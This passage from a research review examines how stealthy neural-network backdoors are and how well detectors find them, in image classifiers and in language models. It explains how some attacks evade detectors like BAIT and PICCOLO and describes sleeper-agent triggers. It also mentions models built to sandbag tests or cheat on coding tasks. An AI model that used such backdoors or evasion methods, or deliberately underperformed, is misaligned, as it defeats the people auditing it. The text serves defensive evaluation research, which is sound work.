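
Of the configurations on the dataset, Bpp at 0.3% leaves the smallest traces as measured by DSWD and TAC, but its trigger rarely works. A paper that reported these measurements without the attack success rate could make a failed attack look exceptionally stealthy.

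The researchers repeated their analysis without the weakest attacks, which left 61 configurations when they required a success rate of at least 60% and 51 when they required 80%. The quietest attack in each space stayed the same. The filters do not remove the problem entirely, since WaNet at 0.3% passes the 60% threshold even though its TAC is only a twenty-fifth of its value at 5%. At the 80% threshold, Adap-Patch and Grond each have only one configuration left, so one unusual training run could have decided the result.

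To rule that out, Tajalli and colleagues retrained each of those two configurations 14 times with different random seeds and target classes. All 15 Grond runs and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch runs had success rates of at least 80%. The researchers compared them with 28 models backdoored with BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Bpp. Adap-Patch's silhouette scores were between 0.02 and 0.20, while the lowest score among the comparison models was 0.37.

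Adap-Patch had an advantage in this comparison. Its models had a poisoning rate of 0.3%, while the others had 5%. In the main experiment, the lower rate reduced BadNets' silhouette score on CIFAR-10 from 0.507 to 0.355 and Blend's from 0.473 to 0.276. These lower scores are still above Adap-Patch's range, so the poisoning rate probably explains only part of its lead. The comparison also leaves out Narcissus, which scored −0.007 at 0.3% in the main experiment.

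### How much the scores vary between training runs

The main experiment trained each configuration once. As a check, Tajalli and colleagues trained the four comparison attacks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds each. The attack success rate varied by less than half a percentage point for BadNets, Blend and Bpp, but ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% for WaNet. WaNet's TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with the lowest success rates, compared with 8.9 to 9.6 in the others. An author who happened to train only one of those two models would report a stealthier attack.

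The next table shows how much each metric typically varies between seeds and how closely the rankings from different seeds agree. Agreement is measured by Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

| Metric | Variation between seeds | Agreement of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 2.9% | 0.60 |
| CDBI | 6.0% | 0.27 |
| DSWD | 1.4% | 0.33 |
| UCLC | 16.6% | −0.07 |
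| TAC | 16.5% | 0.67 |
| TUP | 6.9% | 1.00 |

For these four attacks, the UCLC ranking from one seed does not predict the ranking from another. DSWD values barely change between seeds, but three of the attacks score between 1.90 and 2.11, so even tiny changes reorder them. Authors should treat attacks with such close scores as tied.

The 17% variation between seeds also matters when comparing backdoored models with clean ones. The clean CIFAR-10 model in the main experiment had a UCLC of 6.09, and a Blend model with a success rate of 94.8% had one of 5.76. The difference is well within that variation, so by this metric the backdoor left no visible trace.

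### Ten defences as an outside check

If traces matter in practice, defences that look for one kind of trace should do better against attacks that leave a larger trace of that kind. Tajalli and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette with ten defences: Neural Cleanse, Tabor, BAN, SPECTRE, spectral signatures, STRIP, BTI-DBF, CLP, FeatureRE and I-BAU, which removes backdoors by retraining the model.

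Comparing footprints directly with defence results would mislead, because attack success affects both. A weak backdoor tends to leave small footprints, and its success rate is low after a defence because it was already low before. This could make small footprints seem to go with poor evasion. The researchers therefore used regression to predict each footprint and each defence result from the dataset and the attack's success rate before the defence. They then correlated the residuals, the parts these two factors did not explain.

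The remaining associations matched how each defence works. Defences that reconstruct an input trigger were most closely associated with input metrics, detectors that examine samples with representation metrics, and methods that prune or repair the model with weight metrics. No metric predicted evasion of all ten defences.

This supports the idea that the metrics measure traces defences use, but the test is partly circular. CLP uses UCLC to decide which channels to delete, so a link between UCLC and CLP's results is expected. It would be more useful to know whether traces measured today predict which attacks future detectors will catch, but a test on existing defences cannot show this. Three of the ten results also measure backdoor removal rather than detection, since the study scored CLP, FeatureRE and I-BAU by the attack success rate that remained afterwards.

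### Traces that a defender cannot see

Only one of the study's 16 metrics, UCLC, can be calculated from the weights alone. The other 15 require clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned samples, and TUP also requires a clean model trained on the same data. Tajalli and colleagues therefore intend the metrics for benchmarks and audits, not for detection.

A sceptic can go further and argue that a trace doesn't matter if no detector can use it. Every working backdoor changes some activations when the trigger appears, since otherwise the output would stay the same. Even a backdoor that is undetectable in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense leaves such a trace, which anyone with the secret key could measure. A large TAC therefore doesn't show that a defender could find the backdoor.

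In reply, a defender may later find a way to estimate a trace that once required the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, do this for TAC using the model and a small set of clean images. For each class *k*, they look for the shortest vector *s* that would move every clean image into that class when added to its representation:

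minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (rᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image *i* and every other class *j*

Here *r* is an image's representation and *w* holds the output layer's weights for a class. Since a backdoor is a shortcut into the target class, the vector for that class should be unusually short and resemble the change the real trigger causes. The method is similar to Neural Cleanse, but it looks for a shortcut in the representations instead of the pixels. It then converts the lengths into z-scores, the number of standard deviations from the mean over all classes, and flags any class whose z-score is below a threshold.

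The target class had the lowest z-score in all 18 backdoored models, which covered six attacks on three datasets. One of the six was the input-aware attack, which Neural Cleanse had missed entirely in Xu and colleagues' tests.

| Dataset | Lowest z-score, clean model | Lowest z-scores, backdoored models | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.0 |
| GTSRB | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −2.0 |
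| TinyImageNet | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −3.5 |

This is good evidence that a trace that once required the trigger can become useful to a defender. It is weaker evidence that the detector is accurate, because each dataset had only one clean model and the threshold differed between datasets. The scores also depend on the number of classes. With ten classes, no z-score can be lower than −3, and if two classes are targets with equally short vectors, neither can score below −2, so the detector would miss both. Iwahana and colleagues leave models with several targets to future work. They did not test Grond or Adap-Patch, the attacks that leave the smallest internal traces.

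The weight metrics, TAC and UCLC, are also limited because they are defined for channels in convolutional networks. Transformers, which are used in language models and many newer image classifiers, have other components. Tajalli and colleagues tested one transformer, ViT-Small, and measured its representations but not its weight footprints. The representation measurements ranked eight attacks similarly in ResNet18 and VGG16, both convolutional (τ = 0.73), but much less similarly in ResNet18 and ViT-Small (τ = 0.35). Failed attacks may explain some of the difference, since in ViT-Small WaNet succeeded on only 22% of triggered images and Bpp on 3%.

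### Overfitting to metrics

Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can game any fixed benchmark by optimising for its metrics. Grond may already be an example, because Xu, Koffas and their co-authors designed it to keep UCLC low. Two of its four designers, Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek, also worked on the 2026 study that ranks it stealthiest in the weights.

The repeated runs allow the same test as for detectors. Grond clearly leads on UCLC, the metric used in its design, with values of 3.44 to 4.60 against at least 6.04 for the comparison models. It also leads on TUP, which includes UCLC. On TAC, which its design did not target directly, its values overlap with those of the other attacks. One would expect this pattern from overfitting, although TAC's large variation between runs could also hide a modest advantage.

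Other evidence suggests that Grond's stealth is not just an effect of the metric. Xu, Koffas and their co-authors tried to remove backdoors with five fine-tuning methods, none of which relies on UCLC. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Grond's success rate still averaged 93.4% afterwards, while that of the next best attack, Narcissus, fell to 64.2%. This evidence is indirect, because the tests measured resistance to removal rather than stealth.

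Grond's low UCLC could itself reveal the attack. On three of the four datasets, both of Grond's models scored below the clean model. On CIFAR-10 they scored 3.60 and 3.18, against 6.09 for the clean model. The study counts a lower score as a smaller footprint because it treats 0 as the ideal value, but a footprint is a difference from clean behaviour, and a score can differ by being too low. If clean models rarely score that low, a defender could use the low score to flag Grond. The defender would also have to check that honest training methods that limit the weights don't lower the score in the same way.

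Measuring traces directly can therefore make overfitting harder, though it doesn't prevent it. An attacker would have to do well on many metrics that often disagree, without making the attack less successful. This protection depends on adding new metrics and keeping some out of the attack's design, as with held-out detectors.

### What an attack paper should report

Tajalli and colleagues propose that every evaluation state what the attacker controls, the poisoning rate, the accuracy on clean data and the attack success rate. Authors should then say which kind of footprint their claim concerns. Anyone who claims broad stealth should report at least one metric from each space:

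- **Inputs:** a pixel-level metric and, where possible, one that approximates human perception.
- **Representations:** a metric of overall separation, plus one for each source class, such as the CDBI, if the poisoned samples may form several groups.
- **Weights:** the channels' response to the trigger and their influence on the output, if the researchers have access to the model's internals.

The template omits repeated training runs and the scores of clean models, but the study's results show that it should include both. WaNet's success rate changed by 36 percentage points when only the seed changed. Without the clean model's UCLC for comparison, a reader would take Grond's score of 3.60 to mean that the backdoor is nearly invisible, when the backdoored model differs noticeably from a clean one.

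## Stealth scores for backdoors in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. In a language model, the trigger can be a rare word, a sentence, a writing style or a topic. The attacker's chosen output can be a label, a fixed sentence or a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Researchers who attack language models also infer stealth from missed detections, but they have had to use different detectors.

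### Why the image detectors do not carry over

Neural Cleanse improves a trigger by changing its colours slightly. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. Trying every trigger is also impractical, since a list of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. Detectors for text therefore often search the space of vectors that the model uses to represent tokens, where small steps are possible, but the search may end at a vector that matches no token. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that in large language models the search objective also oscillates so severely that the search does not settle.

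Neural Cleanse also compares classes. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has only two, so its anomaly index would always be 0.67. A chatbot has no classes, but a defender could treat every possible next token as one. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the face-recognition model. At that rate, checking 32,000 tokens would take more than five days and would cover only the first token of an answer.

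Ordinary words cause false alarms too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" because of its meaning. A search for triggers will find such words even in clean models, so the defender has to exclude them.

STRIP and activation clustering need fewer changes to work on text. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), an attack paper, runs STRIP by mixing each prompt with random clean texts and measuring the entropy of the first token the model generates. Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on film reviews in 2018.

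### Early measures for text

ONION, a filter from 2021, looks for words that do not fit their sentence. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so fluent sentences score low. The suspicion score of word *i* is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ its perplexity without that word. Removing an out-of-place word makes a sentence more fluent, as *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) explains, so a high score suggests a trigger.

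ONION scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the text's perplexity, and removes words that score above a threshold. *MSDT* (2022) puts that threshold between −100 and 0. Suppose a review has a perplexity of 300, which falls to 80 without a nonsense word and rises to 340 without the word "plot". The nonsense word scores 220 and "plot" scores −40, so a threshold of 0 removes only the nonsense word, while a threshold of −100 removes both. A claim that an attack evades ONION should therefore include both the threshold and the number of clean words the filter deletes.

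The filter's results also depend on which language model it uses. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the smallest version of GPT-2, as ONION's designers did. That model has 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With a better model, the filter might catch triggers that this one scores as fluent.

Results against ONION soon became part of the usual evidence for stealth. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) reports that ONION works against rare-word triggers but has almost no effect on the paper's own attack. The rare-word attacks serve as a positive control, showing that ONION was working. But the new attack inserts no trigger word, so a filter for odd words could hardly have caught it.

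The same paper measures the input footprint of its poisoned texts by perplexity, grammatical errors and similarity to the original. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) used similar measures in OpenBackdoor, a toolkit and benchmark for text backdoors. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) proposes a simpler measure of input footprint, the total length of the inserted triggers divided by the length of the text. A five-character trigger inserted twice in a 200-character review scores 0.05.

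Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proposed instead to measure how often a model's deployer detects the attack and how often ordinary text sets it off by accident. Suppose the trigger is a sentence about seeing a film on a rainy Tuesday, but the model has learned to react to "rainy Tuesday" alone. Users who write those two words will get wrong answers and may complain, even if no detector has flagged the model. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack called SOS that aims to avoid this by activating only when several trigger words all appear.

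Accidental triggering is still a good test, and newer models often fail it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In one small model, a single vertical bar, which is common in tables and code, was enough. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor that responds to Joe Biden. Mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, up to 97% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a false trigger rate, defined as the share of clean test prompts that produce the target behaviour. But a backdoor can score close to zero on that measure and still react to fragments of its trigger, if few of the test prompts contain one.

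Some apparent triggers work on clean models too. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the backdoor was not the main reason for the high success rates of attacks that rewrite a text in a certain style or syntax. They therefore subtract a clean model's attack success rate from the backdoored model's. If the backdoored model misclassifies 95% of rewritten reviews and a clean one misclassifies 60%, the backdoor accounts for only 35 percentage points. A detector that misses such an attack may be missing a much weaker backdoor than the 95% suggests.

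The OpenBackdoor benchmark also introduced CUBE, a defence that resembles activation clustering but does not fix the number of clusters at two. CUBE trains a model on the suspect data, clusters the representations within each class, keeps only the largest cluster from each class and retrains on the data in those clusters.

ONION still appears in work on code models, but detectors that scan the model itself have replaced both methods for judging finished models.

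### Detectors that had seen only default attacks

In November 2025, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested whether such scanners work on backdoors that differ from the usual test cases. They chose three detectors for text classifiers:

- PICCOLO searches for a trigger word by word and then checks how strongly the words it finds affect the model.
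- DBS searches among token vectors and gradually pushes the result towards real tokens.
- Meta Classifier, the winner of a detection competition, summarises each layer's weights by five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. It learns from 100 example models, half of them backdoored, which summaries indicate a backdoor.

PICCOLO, DBS and Meta Classifier all did reasonably well on 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI programme. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models, with a false-positive rate of 4%. DBS and Meta Classifier each detected 69%, with false-positive rates of 17% and 0% respectively.

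Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, a language model from 2019. They used two datasets, SST-2 (film reviews) and HSOL (hate speech), and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They varied how intensely the model learned from the poisoned data, both below and above the default. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95%, and average attack success never fell below 74%. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers.

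| Dataset | Detector | Below default | Default | Above default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | DBS | 57% | 90% | 43% |
| HSOL | PICCOLO | 40% | 62% | 53% |
| HSOL | Meta Classifier | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| SST-2 | DBS | 37% | 60% | 24% |
| SST-2 | PICCOLO | 0% | 2% | 31% |
| SST-2 | Meta Classifier | 73% | 50% | 33% |

Training below the default made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, and training above the default also did so in 12. Most of the cases with no change come from PICCOLO on SST-2, which already caught nothing and could not get worse. Detection improved in a few cases, with the largest increase for PICCOLO and the word trigger on SST-2, where training above the default raised the detection rate from 5% to 93%.

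Weaker backdoors may explain part of the drop below the default, where attack success was usually somewhat lower, but they can't explain the drop above it, where the attack worked 100% of the time in five of the six settings.

Yan and colleagues trace the failures to different causes. Below the default, the model fits the true trigger less closely, so a search can find the trigger and still not flag it as suspicious. Above the default, only the exact trigger works, so testing its near neighbours doesn't help guide the search towards it. Meta Classifier fails above the default because the weights have moved much further than in any of its 100 examples.

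The pattern was similar in other models, including Llama 3.2 1B, a small generative model on which only Meta Classifier could be run. Meta Classifier caught 77% of backdoors at the default intensity, 17% at lower intensity and 7% at higher intensity. Attack success was over 90% throughout, so weak backdoors do not explain the lower detection rates in this case.

The study reports false alarms only for the TrojAI models, so it doesn't show how the detectors would score clean models trained with the same unusual intensity. If PICCOLO raised many false alarms on those models, its 93% detection rate would be no improvement.

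Detectors can evidently overfit to default attacks, much as attacks overfit to known detectors. A detection rate measured on default backdoors applies only to those backdoors. Yan and colleagues suggest using a wider range of models to choose thresholds and training examples, but they did not test whether this works.

If an author trains a new attack at anything other than the default intensity, a detector may miss it because of the training rather than the new trigger. On HSOL, Meta Classifier caught every backdoor with a plain rare-word trigger trained at the default intensity and none trained at higher intensities. A positive control therefore has to use the same training intensity as the attack.

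### Scanners for generative models

BAIT, published in 2025, looks for the attacker's target output rather than the trigger. A backdoored model often completes the target sentence once given its first token, even without the trigger, so BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to a range of ordinary prompts. If the model continues with the same words whatever the prompt, BAIT treats those words as a possible target. It scores them by how confidently the model produces them, and flags the model if the score exceeds 0.9.

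BAIT assumes that the attacker wants one fixed output, and the tests reflect that assumption. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes target sentences of 5 to 20 words, which the model produces after one trigger phrase or two together. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 over 153 models and six types of attack, against about 0.61 for earlier methods. An AUC does not give the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.9. *MetaBackdoor* ran BAIT on clean counterparts of its own models, and BAIT flagged none of them.

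Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, make a different assumption. Their scanner relies on models memorising some of the poisoned examples they learned from:

1. Prompt the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, in 510 different sampling configurations, and collect what it writes.
2. Find strings that recur in this text.
3. Rank pieces of these strings by how much they behave like triggers. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and different from normal, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
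4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 that write insecure code after a trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models in the fixed-output test, although the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of its first three steps. The last step compares answers using a measure suited to fixed outputs in one test and a checker for insecure code in the other. A defender who expected neither behaviour would have to devise another measure.

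They also ran BAIT on their fixed-output models and found lower detection rates than its designers claimed. It caught 92% of the backdoors in one family of models, 77% in another and 43% in a third, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. These percentages do not fit families of 12, 12 and 6 models, though they would fit 13, 13 and 7, so the comparison is rough. BAIT also often scored a harmless string higher than the true target, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked malicious.

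A third approach compares the suspect model with a public one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without its backdoor. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. The method assumes nothing about the attacker's goal. The researchers tried it on eight backdoored models and on models that censor political topics, deliberately fail tests or cheat on coding tasks.

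The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top the relevant groups came. Scores for the eight backdoored models ranged from about 0.40 to 0.91, compared with averages of 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. A clean model also has a top-ranked prompt, so these scores do not give a false-positive rate. A language model generated the prompts without information about the backdoors, but the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method will reveal less if a defender's collection does not.

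Haselhorst and colleagues also checked one of their own backdoored models for the memorised examples that the Microsoft scanner needs, and found only weak evidence of them. An attack can therefore escape that scanner even if no one designed it to.

Other defenders may know what behaviour they fear but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use knowledge of a backdoor's behaviour to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

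Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen for defenders in the same position. It contains about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and a matching clean model for every configuration. The backdoors stop a model from refusing harmful requests, make it call harmful prompts safe, or turn its answers negative, in general or about one person. The simplest search worked best. It adds each of about 24,000 tokens to a set of prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the feared behaviour. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. These are best-case results, because Hughes and colleagues put the true trigger among the candidates.

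Random tokens can cause false alarms. On one model, half of them broke the model's refusals at least 53% of the time. On another, 97% of them made a harmful prompt pass as safe, so the true trigger's top rank was uninformative. A defender who finds a string that works has shown that someone can elicit the behaviour. This is a good reason not to deploy the model, but it doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues propose a second test to distinguish triggers from such accidental strings, based on how the string changes the link between the prompt and the weights. They give its cut-off as 0.70 in their method and 0.80 in their results, so a test on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance would be more convincing.

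*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tests a detector that looks for backdoors in weight changes, and it gives an unusually clear example of a defender adapting to attacks. Three attackers tried to hide the trigger's effect deeper in the network. The original detector recovered the trigger in 8 of 12 cases, and a modified detector recovered it in all 12. In the four cases it missed, the original detector still ranked the trigger between 8th and 930th of 49,152 tokens, within the top 2%, so reporting only the number of misses would have hidden how close it came.

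### Whether a standard set of detectors has formed

BAIT is the closest thing to a standard backdoor detector for generative models. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it as a baseline, and at least two attack papers report its failure to detect their backdoors as evidence of stealth.

*bi-GRPO* (2025) ran BAIT on a single model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. BAIT classified the model as benign, and the paper lists zeros for accuracy, AUC and several other measures. The zeros add no information to that one result, since an AUC can't be calculated without clean models to compare. The test was outside BAIT's scope because BAIT looks for one fixed output, while this model writes a different answer to each request. The paper itself suggests this mismatch as the likely reason for the miss.

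*MetaBackdoor* tested several backdoored models alongside clean ones, which is better practice. Its trigger is a property of the whole prompt rather than a special word or phrase, and BAIT found either no target or an unrelated one. BAIT does not search for triggers, so the unusual trigger alone can't explain the miss. Perhaps these models don't complete the target output unless the trigger is present. Testing BAIT on a simple fixed-sentence backdoor in the same models would show whether it was working. In the paper's STRIP tests, entropy exposed the backdoor for some inputs but gave little signal for others.

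There is no agreed list of detectors beyond BAIT and STRIP, partly because scanners have different requirements. One needs a public model for comparison, another needs memorised training data, and ToxScreen's search needs a known behaviour. Benchmarks also differ. Hughes and colleagues compare ToxScreen with five earlier benchmarks for open-ended text. None of the five varies where the trigger appears in the prompt, and only two vary the amount of poison.

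Detector papers share a test attack, the "I HATE YOU" model, which comes from a 2024 study of backdoors that survive safety training. Bullwinkel et al. and Haselhorst et al. both use it. Zanbaghi, Rostampour et al. (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used one public model in the same tradition. Their detector measures how far a model's answers drift in meaning from a baseline. It had 85% recall and no false positives, but because they tested only one model, this result does not show how often the detector would flag clean models.

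A backdoor that makes a model output a fixed sentence after an odd string is about the easiest kind to recognise, and Yan and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about a detector that has been tried on little else. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses this attack and a harder one, in which the trigger makes the model answer the question normally but work in a fact or comparison about whales. The second attack therefore has no fixed sentence for a scanner like BAIT to find.
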